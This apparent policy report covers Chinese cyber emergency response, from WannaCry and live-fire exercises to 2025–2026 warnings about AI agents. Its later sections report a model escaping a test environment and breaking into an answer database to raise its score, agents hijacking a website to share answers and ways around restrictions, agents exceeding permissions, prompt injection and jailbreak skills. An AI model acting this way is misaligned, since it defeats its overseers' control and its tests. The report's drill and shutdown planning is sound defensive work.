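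The figure of 29,372 infected organisations is harder to explain, because CNCERT could see only 18,000 infected addresses in the country. Qihoo 360 may have detected infections inside networks through its antivirus software. More likely, reporters reported a count of attacked addresses as a count of infected organisations. Caixin Global described the nearly 30,000 as addresses under attack, and Bangkok Post's *29,000 Chinese institutions hit by 'ransomware'* described the 4,341 educational institutions as about 15% of the addresses attacked, which matches their share of the 29,372. One Chinese newspaper printed the same education figure for the same hour but gave the total as 39,730 organisations, probably by mistake.

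The dispute over universities has a similar explanation. Qihoo 360's education figure is more than twice the education network's count of 1,600 universities, so it must include schools and research institutes or count some institutions several times. The two sides also had different incentives, since Qihoo 360 sells security software and the network was defending its own record. Qihoo 360 itself said on 15 May that the feared widespread infection had not happened, according to Radio Free Asia's *China Issues Cybersecurity Alert as Ransomware Attack Highlights Security Loopholes*.

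CNCERT's figure of about 18,000 addresses on 14 May is the best starting point for estimating infections in China, though it probably misses many on closed networks. Nobody has a reliable total for the damage. In *WannaCry hackings expose weaknesses* (Cui and Xie, 2017), Yan said the damage was hard to calculate because so much of it was interrupted work.

### Did officials activate the plan?

The authorities already had the text of the plan, so they could have activated it. A CCTV programme broadcast in September 2017 said the country's cybersecurity emergency plan was quickly activated, but it did not give the level or name the person or body that made the decision.

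Zhao's presentation dates the large-scale discovery of the worm to 20:20 on 12 May and reports that the emergency response level rose to "extremely serious". If Zhao was using the 2017 plan's levels, this was a level I response, and leaders should have set up a national headquarters that evening.

There are good reasons to doubt this. Antiy says it raised its internal response to level A, its highest, at the same time, 20:20. Antiy supports CNCERT in emergencies and appears by name in Zhao's slides, so Zhao may have taken the entry from the company's timeline. Officials would also have had to act remarkably fast to grade the outbreak and start a national response on a Friday night, about 20 minutes after mass infections began.

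Beijing Review's *Cyberspace Authority Warns of Ransomware Attack* (2017) summarised the CAC's statement of 15 May, which named the police and the industry, education, banking and cyberspace authorities among those that had responded. The summary mentions no plan, response level or headquarters. Radio Free Asia called the CAC's advice a nationwide alert but did not report a warning colour.

Officials probably used parts of the plan, but the public record does not show that they formally activated a level I response or issued a red warning. The incident's correct grade is debatable. Thousands of petrol stations lost card and phone payments, which could count as widespread paralysis of an important system, although they could still sell petrol for cash.

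### What worked

CNCERT had national figures by midday on Saturday, only about 16 hours after mass infections began, and updated them the next morning. WannaCry was well suited to this kind of monitoring because every machine still spreading the worm had to contact others through a known port.

The public instructions were also practical. Harbin Engineering University adapted CNCERT's manual for its own users. Its version, *应对 Windows 操作系统勒索软件“WannaCry”处置手册*, tells people with an infected computer to disconnect it, start it from a rescue disk, save any usable files, and then either reinstall Windows or run Antiy's removal tool. It tells owners of uninfected computers to disconnect them, turn on the firewall and block port 445 before reconnecting to install the patch. This order matters because an unprotected computer could be infected while downloading the patch.

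CNCERT published the manual about 43 hours after mass infections began, which is slow for a worm. It had published its announcement the day before, and security companies had been even faster. DBAPPSecurity published detailed instructions on Saturday, including advice to unplug the network cable before switching a computer on. But CNCERT's manual arrived before most offices reopened, and CNCERT could reach organisations that bought nothing from these companies.

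The police also worked with the companies. In a Xinhua report from 16 May 2017, Guo Qiquan, chief engineer of the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau, said officers were tracking new versions of WannaCry, sending out warnings and sending experts to important sectors to install patches. Police were also investigating the attack. The report doesn't include the number of organisations helped, so it is hard to tell how much this achieved.

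One official warning was misleading. On Sunday three Beijing agencies announced that a new "WannaCry 2.0" had no kill switch, and the media repeated it widely. According to Antiy's slides, 2.0 was the version that had caused the outbreak from the start, while 1.0 was an earlier program from March that did not spread by itself. The Russian company Kaspersky had also withdrawn its claim to have found a sample without the switch. Antiy later examined one, but it came from a damaged copy that could not encrypt files. In either case, the right response was to install the patch.

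### What failed

Organisations trusted closed networks too much. Many police, government and company systems had no direct internet connection or only a restricted one, and their owners had often neglected to patch the computers inside. Guo blamed the infections on unauthorised outside connections and on staff who used the same USB stick on internal and external machines. Once inside, the worm could move from one unpatched computer to the next.

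Antiy's Xiao Xinguang made the same criticism on CCTV, and the company's slides add that organisations had not built security into their networks from the start. CNCERT's sensors monitor the public internet, so they were least useful on internal networks, where some of the worst damage occurred. The kill switch did not help on fully closed networks either, because the worm would keep running if it could not reach the registered address.

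Old and pirated software made the outbreak worse by leaving many machines vulnerable. About one in five Chinese PCs still ran Windows XP, according to Keizer. Microsoft no longer supported XP, though it released a patch for it during the outbreak. Global Voices noted that many pirated copies of Windows also did not receive security updates. These facts do not show what share of the infected machines ran XP or pirated software, and plenty of organisations with newer, licensed copies may have put off installing the patch for their version.

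### Response and luck

Official accounts gave most of the credit to China's own response. CCTV's programme attributed the containment to government, companies and the media, and did not mention the kill switch. Zhao's slides describe the worm as under control at 15:00 on 14 May, exactly when CNCERT released its manual, so the manual could hardly have had any effect by then.

CNCERT counted an average of 520,000 computers under attack per hour from Saturday to Sunday, and 213,000 from Monday to Tuesday, a fall of 59%. Zhang Shuai, a CNCERT engineer interviewed in *Cyber sleuths* (Cui, 2017), attributed the fall mainly to people starting to install the patch. This is plausible, because the kill switch was already working for part of the weekend and so cannot easily explain the whole fall. But organisations were also disconnecting and cleaning infected machines, and the effects cannot be separated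 using these figures.

The kill switch probably did more to slow the first wave. In an analysis circulated by the SANS Institute, Cisco's researchers also credited it with reducing the damage. Chinese agencies had no part in it. The attackers had left a weakness in their own program, and a researcher abroad registered the address before most Chinese users received any instructions. Officials could not count on finding such a switch in another worm, or in an AI model that had escaped control.

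The timing also helped, because mass infections began on a Friday evening, when many office computers were off. Officials and companies had the weekend to tell people what to do before switching them on. If the worm had arrived at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday and the response had taken just as long, the manual would have come out early on Thursday, after staff had spent two working days on vulnerable machines.

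The operators had blocked port 445 before the WannaCry outbreak, which protected many home users whether or not they read a warning. Because the block was already in place, it is evidence of good preparation by the operators rather than a fast emergency response.

### Lessons at the time

At CNCERT's annual conference in Qingdao later in May, Yang Peng, a senior engineer at the agency, called WannaCry "just a warning sign" and asked for better defence and warning systems. The government published the 2017 plan the following month. WannaCry may have made publication more urgent, but USITO linked the plan to the new Cybersecurity Law, which had taken effect on 1 June.

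Yang also told the conference that some companies in key sectors had gone three years without noticing that hackers had planted a virus in their systems and stolen their data. WannaCry put a ransom demand on its victims' screens within hours, so even a company with no monitoring would have known something was wrong.

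## Live-fire defence exercises and tests of AI systems

WannaCry exposed unpatched computers whose owners had relied too much on closed networks to protect them. Live-fire exercises are meant to find such weaknesses before a real attack. Authorised attackers try to break into live systems while the owners defend them, and the owners then fix the weaknesses that let the attackers in.

The Ministry of Public Security runs the main national series of exercises, called HW or Huwang ("protect the network"). Chinese industry accounts date the first exercise to 2016, when the ministry worked with the civil aviation authorities and State Grid, the larger of the country's two main grid operators. Talbert (2026) writes in *Chinese Grid Operators Maintain Offensive Cyber Programs* that the national exercises usually start in July and August but can move with political events.

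Taking part in live-fire exercises is nearly compulsory for important organisations. Under the Ministry of Public Security's *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020), operators of critical information infrastructure, and of other networks that the police rank in the third tier or above, must hold regular drills and fix the problems they find. They must also cooperate with the exercises that the police organise every year. These duties are in addition to the yearly rehearsals under the 2017 plan.

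### An exercise from start to finish

Organisers first choose the organisations to attack and the most important systems in each, such as a bank's payment platform. These organisations usually know they will be attacked and roughly when. They spend the weeks beforehand listing their equipment, closing forgotten websites, installing patches and hiring extra staff.

The attackers include national experts and security companies' penetration testers, whose job is to find flaws by breaking into systems. According to MaGe Linux Operations' *What Is China's "Huwang" Cybersecurity Exercise*, the attackers have a month to get in by any method and leave a marker as proof. The defenders keep watch around the clock.

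Even in exercises that allow attackers to use "any method", organisers normally ban denial-of-service attacks, destructive code and anything else likely to stop a service, because the target may be a working power grid. They also tend to make attackers connect through monitored machines, so that judges can check who did what and stop an attack that goes wrong.

Scoring rules vary from year to year. Attackers generally earn a few points for an employee's password, more for control of an internal server, and the most for the target system. Defenders lose points for break-ins and can win some back by detecting an attack, reporting it with evidence and tracing its source.

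Suppose an attacker sends a fake job application to a power company, and a clerk opens it. The attacker takes over the clerk's computer, finds an administrator's password in a shared folder and uses it to enter the customer billing system. If the company notices the strange login within an hour, disconnects the clerk's computer and sends the judges its records, it may recover part of its score. If it notices nothing, it learns about the break-in from the attacker's report. Either way, it has to change the password, clear out the shared folder and find out why the clerk's computer could reach the billing system. The police can summon managers who keep putting off serious repairs.

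Cities also run their own live-fire exercises. For Shanghai's "Panshi Action", organisers refined the judging rules, selected teams, defined the targets and built the environments for the scenarios. Then 30 security teams carried out real attacks, according to BestHub's *What Shanghai’s “Panshi Action” Cyber Drill Reveals About Industry Security*. The organisers also gave awards to defenders, including the company behind the shopping app POIZON.

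In Chinese reports, "red team" can mean either the defenders or the attackers. Talbert notes that Chinese agencies and large companies call the defenders red and the attackers blue, the opposite of Western practice, while many Chinese security blogs follow the Western convention.

### How many take part

There is no regular public count of participants in the national exercise, so its size has to be judged from partial figures. Botcrawl's *Chinese Cyber Attack Training Exposes Government Network Weaknesses and Red Team Tactics* describes a conference presentation in Changsha about weaknesses in government networks. According to the presentation, governments across the country held more than 46 cyber defence exercises in 2025, with the most in September. That is nearly one a week, though the total may mix large live attacks with much smaller events.

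Hong Kong started later, holding its first attack-and-defence drill, which used real networks, in 2024 and a larger three-day one in October 2025, according to China Daily (2025).

Figures for vulnerabilities are just as patchy. According to an article that Talbert cites, State Grid's attack and defence teams found 1,323 between January and May 2018. The total covers the company's own work as well as any exercises, and it is not broken down by severity, so most of the vulnerabilities could be minor.

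### Weaknesses of the exercises

A defender can protect its score by switching off vulnerable systems until the exercise ends, or by blocking whole ranges of internet addresses at the first sign of an attack. The attackers learn nothing about the systems that were switched off, and these come back online with the same flaws. Organisers can deduct points for these tactics, but they have to tell an evasive shutdown from ordinary maintenance.

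The reward system encourages this behaviour. Under the 2020 guidance, the police assess every locality's cybersecurity work each year, pick model organisations and report the results to Party committees and governments. A manager who expects the Party committee to see the score has good reason to hire a strong team for a month, so a company that looks well defended in August may have only one technician on duty in November.

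Taking part is also expensive. MaGe Linux Operations puts the pay for outside defenders at up to 3,000 yuan a day. At that rate, ten people for 30 days would cost 900,000 yuan, before any equipment or repairs. Large companies can afford this, but a county hospital could hardly do so. Talbert found an April 2024 purchasing document in which Guangdong's grid company set aside about $175,000 of a $6.5 million cybersecurity budget for help with attack and defence skills.

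Skilled people are scarce even for organisations with money. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *2022 White Paper on the Live-Fire Capabilities of Cybersecurity Talents* drew partly on 889 questionnaires. Only 8% of the heads of information and security departments said that their teams had no gaps in their live attack and defence skills. The white paper forecast that China would be short of 3.27 million cybersecurity workers by 2027, while universities were training 30,000 a year.

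The police do not normally publish detailed results of the national exercise, and outsiders cannot tell from a list of award winners whether defences are improving. Some secrecy is sensible, since a list of unrepaired security flaws in the power grid would help real attackers. But officials could publish how long defenders took to notice a break-in, or how many fixed their flaws within three months, without naming anyone.

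Talbert raises a different concern, that grid companies' teams could use the same skills and findings to attack foreign grids. Much of the evidence is ambiguous, because a company has to study attacks on its control systems to defend them. Still, the concern makes foreign companies and governments less likely to share their own findings with Chinese organisers.

The exercises test whether a company notices and stops an intruder, but they do much less to test the officials who would have to grade the incident, warn another sector and decide who is in charge. This may be their biggest limitation for emergency planning.

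### How the method reached AI

In 2025 CNCERT used a similar method, which it called crowd-testing, on AI products. It invited outside security researchers to attack products that were already online and report what they found. More than 500 took part, testing about 15 Chinese models and applications. CNCERT announced that September that they had found 281 flaws, of which 177 were specific to large AI models. The other 104 were conventional security flaws.

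The flaws specific to AI included information leaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page. They also included "improper output", meaning content that the model should have refused to produce. The researchers were therefore testing mainly for security flaws and partly for harmful content, which is different from measuring dangerous capabilities. A tester who gets a chatbot to produce a forbidden paragraph about a virus has found a flaw in its safeguards, but an expert would still have to determine whether the paragraph would help anyone make the virus.

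The count of 281 is also hard to compare with other counts, because it depends on how many people looked for flaws, how long they spent and what the organisers accepted as a flaw. A product may have few reported flaws because fewer people tested it.

On 18 May 2026 CNCERT announced another testing initiative, under the guidance of the CAC and other agencies. It was probably a test of how well AI helps defenders, although Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026) lists it under testing requirements for AI development, which suggests that the AI products themselves were being tested. In September officials released the results of a "2026 test of AI technology applied to cybersecurity", according to *2026年国家网络安全宣传周开幕* (王 and 萧, 2026), a report from the opening of the national cybersecurity week. If this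 was the initiative announced in May, it measured whether AI is useful for security work, which has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

Other organisations test different things:

- CAICT evaluates the safety and security of AI products from companies that register for its assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company that expects to do badly can presumably stay away.
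- A data company and a Shanghai university tested how safely models from around the world answer specialist science questions. They found several kinds of safety problem in some models in certain contexts, according to 新华网's *大语言模型“安全体检”报告为AI治理提供参考* (2026). This comes closer to the misuse of scientific knowledge than CNCERT's crowd-testing did.
- Students attack and defend AI systems in a simulated environment in 上海交通大学's *2026 第二届大学生人工智能安全竞赛* (2026). The organisers set problems such as hidden backdoors, poisoned training data and the theft of private information, in sectors including finance, power and medicine.

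The police have also inspected AI companies. In December 2026, 每日经济新闻 carried the police ministry's findings from a year of checks on registered models and services. Most operators had concentrated on stopping their models from producing unacceptable content, and had no verifiable way to control what happened to the models' output and data. The ministry complained that companies had bought security equipment they didn't use and announced rules they never followed. An emergency plan could easily go unfollowed too if nobody rehearses it.

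### What an AI emergency drill would need

None of these exercises or tests is designed to have a developer, its cloud providers and the government work together to stop a dangerous model. A drill for that purpose would need a different scenario, a wider group of participants, practice in suspending a service, and triggers that everyone had agreed beforehand.

The July 2026 escape from OpenAI's test environment would make a good starting scenario for a drill. According to details published in August by the Ministry of State Security (2026), the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was trying to improve its test score and picked Hugging Face because the company probably held related data. It got out through a previously unknown flaw, then stole login details and broke into the database containing the answers, carrying out tens of thousands of automated operations without human instructions. Investigators reportedly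 had to use a Chinese open model to analyse the attack because leading American models could not process the malicious code. Drill participants should therefore check in advance that their own analysis tools will work.

For the drill, organisers could move the escape to a Chinese developer and add copies of the model on rented servers at two cloud companies. Each participant should receive only the information it would have in a real emergency, because piecing together the full story is the hardest part of the exercise. The developer would know what the model can do, the cloud companies would know which customers' machines are behaving oddly, and CNCERT would know who is under attack.

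A misuse scenario needs other participants. In April 2026 Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and other scientists warned that groups with limited technical skills could acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). One drill could simulate such a group using a popular chatbot to attack hospitals. Another could simulate someone using it to plan a biological attack, which would involve health officials in the response.

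In either scenario, the developer has to practise switching the model off. Staff would need to close the public website and the connections that other companies' software uses, stop background agents, and save records for investigators. They would then need to confirm with each cloud provider that nothing is still running. They would also need to call any hospital or bank that relies on the model, since it may need an hour to go back to manual work.

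Open-weight models need their own version of the drill, focused on decisions made before release, because nobody can switch off copies that people have already downloaded. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A drill could start on day 13 of such a delay, when a test has produced a worrying result and the release is scheduled for the next morning.

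The triggers should be specific enough that a night-shift engineer can act on them. These are illustrations, and the first drill would probably prove some of them unworkable:

| What someone confirms | Who acts first | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|
| A model has reached the internet from a sealed test | Developer | Stop the model, save the records and telephone the duty officer within 15 minutes |
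| A copy is running on servers that the developer does not control | Cloud provider | Isolate the servers and preserve their contents |
| Several users are getting working help with attacks on hospitals | Developer | Close the accounts and suspend the feature involved |
| The developer cannot stop the model, or cannot tell whether it has stopped | Regulators | Order all known hosts to cut off the model |

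### Live drills and tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through a scenario without touching any working systems. It is cheap, can cover a catastrophe, and takes only a few hours of senior officials' time. It is also the best way to discover that two agencies both expect to take charge, or that neither does.

Large crisis exercises elsewhere have emphasised cooperation. More than 300 institutions and companies from 30 European countries joined the Cyber Europe exercise over two days in October 2016 to improve their cooperation in a crisis, according to La Moncloa's *National Security Department of Presidency of the Government coordinates participation of companies* (2016). U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber Guard 16 Fact Sheet* describes a June 2016 exercise in which more than 100 organisations rehearsed a response to destructive attacks on American infrastructure at a military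 facility built for tests and exercises.

Live drills are useful because people are often wrong about their own systems. At a tabletop exercise, an engineer may sincerely say that suspending a chatbot takes five minutes. A live attempt might take two hours because the only person with the password is on a plane, or a forgotten server keeps answering customers. Chinese regulators have particular reason to ask for a demonstration because the police ministry has found unused equipment and rules that exist only on paper.

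A live drill can be run without putting the public at risk. A developer could suspend a real but minor service for ten minutes at night, and rehearse a model's escape on an isolated copy of its network, using a harmless program in place of the model. China already has facilities for this kind of work. CSET examined five of its 19 cyber ranges, which are closed environments for practising attacks, sometimes on replicas of real networks.

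It makes sense to start with tabletop exercises that settle who makes which decision, and then test the technical steps live. Staffing is another reason to start small. 谭 (2026), in *《网络安全人才实战能力报告—AI赋能篇》发布*, reported that many Chinese organisations have no dedicated AI security staff and leave the work to ordinary security or development teams. A month-long AI version of Huwang would take those teams away from the models they are supposed to protect.

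## Chinese cyber warnings about AI tools and attacks on AI services

Chinese cyber agencies have dealt with real problems involving AI since at least early 2025, though they have never rehearsed a full AI emergency in public. They handled these problems with the notices, databases and industry contacts they already had for ordinary software.

### DeepSeek and Ollama in early 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous worldwide in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model that anyone could use for free. On 27 January it announced "large-scale malicious attacks" on its services and limited new registrations. XLab, a research team at the security company Qi'anxin, traced the attacks to early January and reported that two botnets joined them on 30 January.

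These were mostly denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until customers cannot reach it. Operators defend a chatbot in much the same way as a bank's website, by filtering the traffic and adding capacity. Private researchers provided most of the technical detail. No Chinese agency appears to have published an incident grade, warning colour or response level for the attacks, and the CAC's reporting deadlines did not take effect until nine months later.

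DeepSeek's success also led many organisations to run open-weight models on their own machines, often with the free program Ollama. In March 2025 the police ministry's notification centre for cyber and information security warned that Ollama did not ask for a password by default. If the owner had left Ollama open to the internet, a stranger could use the model, steal data or delete files. The owner could fix this by closing outside access or adding a password. An unprotected database would have needed the same warning, so the model's abilities hardly mattered.

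### OpenClaw and the first warning

The open-source agent OpenClaw first appeared in November 2025, under the name Clawdbot. Its users connect it to a language model and a messaging app, then ask it to do tasks such as clearing an inbox or checking them in for a flight. It needs broad access to their files, programs and accounts to do this. Chinese users call it the "lobster", after its logo.

OpenClaw quickly became popular in late January 2026. By January 29, it had collected over 85,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub in about a week, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). CGTN (2026) reported that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were soon renting out servers to run it.

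MIIT's vulnerability database, NVDB, issued the first official warning on 5 February. That was two to three months after the launch, about two weeks after adoption began to surge and one week after Palo Alto Networks' post. The surge was measured in GitHub stars, which reflect developers' interest around the world. MIIT was early relative to the craze among ordinary Chinese users. "Raising" a lobster was a leading topic on the social network Weibo on 8 March, a month after the warning.

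The February notice was written for people who could configure a server. NVDB warned that an agent that runs continuously, makes its own decisions and can use outside resources could be misled or taken over. It advised users to check whether their installation was visible from the internet, reduce its permissions, protect its passwords and keep audit records.

### The rush of notices in March

Official bodies and state media published at least seven notices about OpenClaw between 8 and 22 March:

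- **8 March.** Xinhua introduced OpenClaw to its followers on the social app WeChat and added a risk warning, according to Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026).
- **10 March.** CNCERT published its first risk alert on the agent.
- **11 March.** NVDB followed with "six dos and six don'ts" for offices, IT operations, personal assistants and financial trading, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026).
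- **13 March.** The police ministry's notification centre warned about the growing number of installations open to the internet, as Zhao (2026), in *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw*, reported.
- **13 March.** The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center warned companies that were using OpenClaw in design, production and management.
- **17 March.** The Ministry of State Security released a safety manual for the general public.
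- **22 March.** CNCERT and an industry body, the Cyberspace Security Association of China, issued joint guidelines.

CNCERT's alert of 10 March covered four risks, which AI Safety in China summarised. They are worth separating because they need different remedies.

The first is prompt injection. *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026) reports that hidden instructions in a web page could make the agent reveal the keys to its owner's system. Developers can make an agent less likely to follow such instructions, but they cannot simply remove the weakness, because the agent needs to read web pages.

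Another risk, which involves no attacker, is that the agent misunderstands what its user wants and, for example, permanently deletes emails it should have sorted. A university's notice to its staff and students, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, describes much the same risk and adds that it is especially high with smaller or older models.

The other two risks are more familiar. Criminals can write add-ons that steal keys or install a backdoor, and intruders can exploit flaws that researchers have published. Removing the add-on or installing a patch fixes most of these problems.

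The police ministry's centre said more about the agent's own behaviour. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that the centre's alert listed agents that ignore their users' instructions, exceed their permissions or delete data, as well as missing passwords and unencrypted chat records. By then, Chinese cyber officials were warning the public about what an AI system might do unprompted, though on the scale of one person's computer.

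The state security ministry's manual, nicknamed the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", covered device takeover, data theft and malicious plugins, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026). It also covered the spread of misinformation, which the more technical agencies had mostly not addressed. The manual was also an attempt to curb the market's enthusiasm, according to DIGITIMES's *China reins in OpenClaw surge, flags AI agent security risks*.

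The joint guidelines of 22 March were more practical, with separate advice for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. They told individuals to install OpenClaw on a spare device or inside an isolated environment, keep it off their everyday work computer and never run it with administrator rights. They told cloud providers to assess its security and strengthen the basic protections on their servers.

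TC260 then drafted a practice guide covering installation through removal, and the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed group, began collecting good practice from cloud providers and testing their platforms. Working with cloud providers is sensible because thousands of customers may never read a CNCERT notice, but they will get safer settings if the company that sells them a one-click installation changes the defaults.

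### Limits in state bodies

Government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, also received private notices about OpenClaw in early March. The details come from unnamed people cited in a Bloomberg report, which The Star published as *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some staff could no longer install the agent on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network. Others needed approval first. Several organisations told staff who had already installed it to inform their superiors, so that technicians could check the software and perhaps remove it. One person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel.

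Reuters could not immediately verify this, as Parashuraman (2026) noted in a short item with the same headline. The account is plausible because the public warnings of the same week gave employers good reason to act, but it does not establish who sent the notices or whether a single central order prompted them.

Other parts of the Chinese state were promoting OpenClaw at the same time. Local agencies in cities from Shenzhen to Wuxi offered multimillion-yuan subsidies to start-ups that built on it, and Tencent, Alibaba and several AI companies sold their own simplified versions. Banning bank staff from using OpenClaw is compatible with subsidizing start-ups that build on it, because a bank has more to lose, but together the two policies gave the public a confusing idea of how dangerous the agent was.

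### Whether the warnings changed behaviour

The warnings reached many people, probably more than most weekly vulnerability reports do. According to AI Safety in China, "safe lobster farming manual" passed a million views on the social network RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's alert more than 100,000 times.

People also appear to have acted on the warnings. The University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave its users a checklist, *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, with commands to check whether OpenClaw's usual port, 18789, was open to the campus network. The university also told them to set an access token of at least 32 random characters and replace any keys that OpenClaw had stored as plain text. Traders on resale platforms, some of whom had presumably charged to install the agent a few weeks earlier, began offering to remove it for a fee, according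 to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026).

None of this shows how many installations became safer. The university notice on safe use mentions more than 340,000 OpenClaw installations open to the internet worldwide, but gives no figure for China and nothing to compare it with. CNCERT could have measured the change fairly easily. An exposed installation answers on a known port, so CNCERT could have counted such machines in China on 9 March and again on 9 April. It published similar counts within a day of the WannaCry outbreak, but no comparable series for OpenClaw seems to be public.

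The private notices to banks and agencies probably had the most direct effect, because employers can check their own computers and discipline staff, whereas home users could ignore all seven public notices.

### Malicious skills and a "backdoor"

CNCERT's notice of 9 June 2026 covered harmful add-ons, or "skills", that people openly advertised for breaking a model's safety limits or earning money by mining cryptocurrency. *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) described a grey market for them.

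The victims were unusual because people who install a jailbreaking skill often want the model to produce forbidden content, and may not mind that the skill is "malicious" in CNCERT's sense. The notice instead appealed to their self-interest. According to 每日经济新闻, it warned that users could lose their accounts, slow down their devices or get caught up in money laundering. This is reasonable advice for a curious teenager, but it would do little to deter someone who wanted a jailbroken model for a serious crime.

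NVDB's warning of 8 July, about Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, was more political. NVDB staff said that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 contained a "backdoor" that sent users' location and identity markers to a remote server without consent. They called the harm serious and told organisations to uninstall or upgrade the software, according to 每日经济新闻's *工信部发布关于防范AI编程工具Claude Code安全后门隐患的风险提示* (2026).

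手机中国's *工信部发布风险提示：Claude Code存在安全后门隐患* (2026) explains that when someone used Claude Code through a proxy, the program checked whether the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi, and whether the proxy's address matched a built-in list of Chinese domains and AI laboratories. It encoded the results in small punctuation changes in the text it sent to Anthropic, such as a slash instead of a hyphen in the date. The head of Claude Code said the company had started this as an experiment in March, to stop unauthorised resale and the use of Claude's output to train rival models, and would remove it.

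Whether this counts as a backdoor depends partly on the definition. Anthropic described it as a measure against abuse and bars users in China from the product, according to AFP's *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). A hidden channel in a tool with access to a company's source code is still a legitimate concern for a security agency, even if the people using the tool were not supposed to have it. Bork's *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* places the affair within a wider conflict over model theft and access restrictions.

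NVDB was slower to detect the code than a single developer. Anthropic added the code on 2 April. The developer took the program apart and described the code on Reddit on 30 June, and on 3 July Alibaba told staff that it would ban the tool from 10 July. NVDB credited its own monitoring, but its warning came on 8 July, 97 days after the code appeared, eight days after the Reddit post and five days after Alibaba's decision. The database was still useful for spreading the news to companies that do not follow Reddit.

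### Foreign models that can hack

Officials treated American models with strong hacking skills, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as a different kind of problem. These models can find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. The danger is that someone could use them to attack Chinese systems, and Chinese users cannot patch the models to prevent this.

People in the industry were voicing this worry by early summer. At a security conference, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of Qihoo 360, said that Mythos had made finding flaws about a hundred times faster and cut the cost to less than a thousandth, according to Xinhua. Zhou also called for China to have its own AI for finding vulnerabilities, a kind of product 360 has a commercial interest in selling. At the same event, Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, was more concerned about agents that make their own decisions. With such agents,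 in Zhao's view, the risk grows from technical failure to "loss of control" over the decision itself.

On 1 September Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, included both worries in an official list of five AI risks. Wang said the leap in some models' ability to find flaws had undermined defences based on patching and fixed rules. The same item covered recent cases of models escaping test environments and attacking real systems, according to 太原新闻网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The last item was other countries' "technological hegemony", including export controls and what Wang called false test reports about foreign rivals' models.

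Two weeks later, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in the CAC's journal that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, pointed out that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. The first of Chen's six concerns was the political risk that people could use generative AI to cheaply produce rumours and incite confrontation. Chen also called for a risk-control system.

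Foreign governments had similar fears, and threats came from both inside and outside China. Martin notes that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had warned in June that frontier models could change hacking within months. Reports of vulnerabilities had since reached record levels, but attacks had not risen in proportion. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Around the same time, a small team in California said it had used AI to build a worm that could compromise millions of WeChat accounts, according to AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026).

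These speeches and articles are much harder to act on than the OpenClaw notices. A technician at a power company could read NVDB's advice in February and know which settings to change. Chen's article warns that attackers may soon find flaws faster, but gives a technician no way to tell which systems to fix first. This is partly unavoidable, because nobody knows in advance which flaws a model will find. Officials could still have set shorter deadlines for installing patches at critical infrastructure, but the published accounts include no such measure.

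### Warnings about AI behaviour in late 2026

On 17 September the state security ministry published its clearest warning about AI systems themselves. It said a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a foreign website during test tasks and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The ministry advised immediately stopping any agent that acts without authorisation and preserving the records, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026).

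The ministry also complained that the companies had noticed the odd behaviour within weeks but issued no specific public warning, and that similar activity later appeared on another platform. The criticism is fair, but China's rules might not have produced a faster warning. Damage to a hobbyists' website would probably fall below the CAC's reporting threshold, so a Chinese developer could also have kept quiet.

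The police ministry issued the newest official statement on 6 December, after its year of inspections. It reminded companies that registering a model is an entry procedure and doesn't prove the model is safe, and that a business which builds a public service on someone else's registered model must do its own security assessment, 每日经济新闻 reported. The ministry also recommended better detection and blocking of high-risk requests, which could help when someone misuses a chatbot that is working normally. Wang had already listed such misuse in September, warning that people could use AI to produce illegal or harmful information and that it made sensitive fields such as biology and genetics easier to enter, according to 太原新闻网. Neither the ministry nor Wang named a particular threat.

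### What kinds of problem these were

| Case | Main kind of problem | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Attack on a service | DeepSeek and its network providers |
| Ollama, March 2025 | Insecure default settings | Users and the developer |
| OpenClaw, February to March 2026 | Software flaws, criminal misuse and unintended action by the agent | Users, employers, cloud providers and the developer |
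| Skills, June 2026 | Criminal misuse, sometimes with the user's help | Users and the sites that host skills |
| Claude Code, July 2026 | A hidden function that the manufacturer added on purpose | Users and Anthropic |
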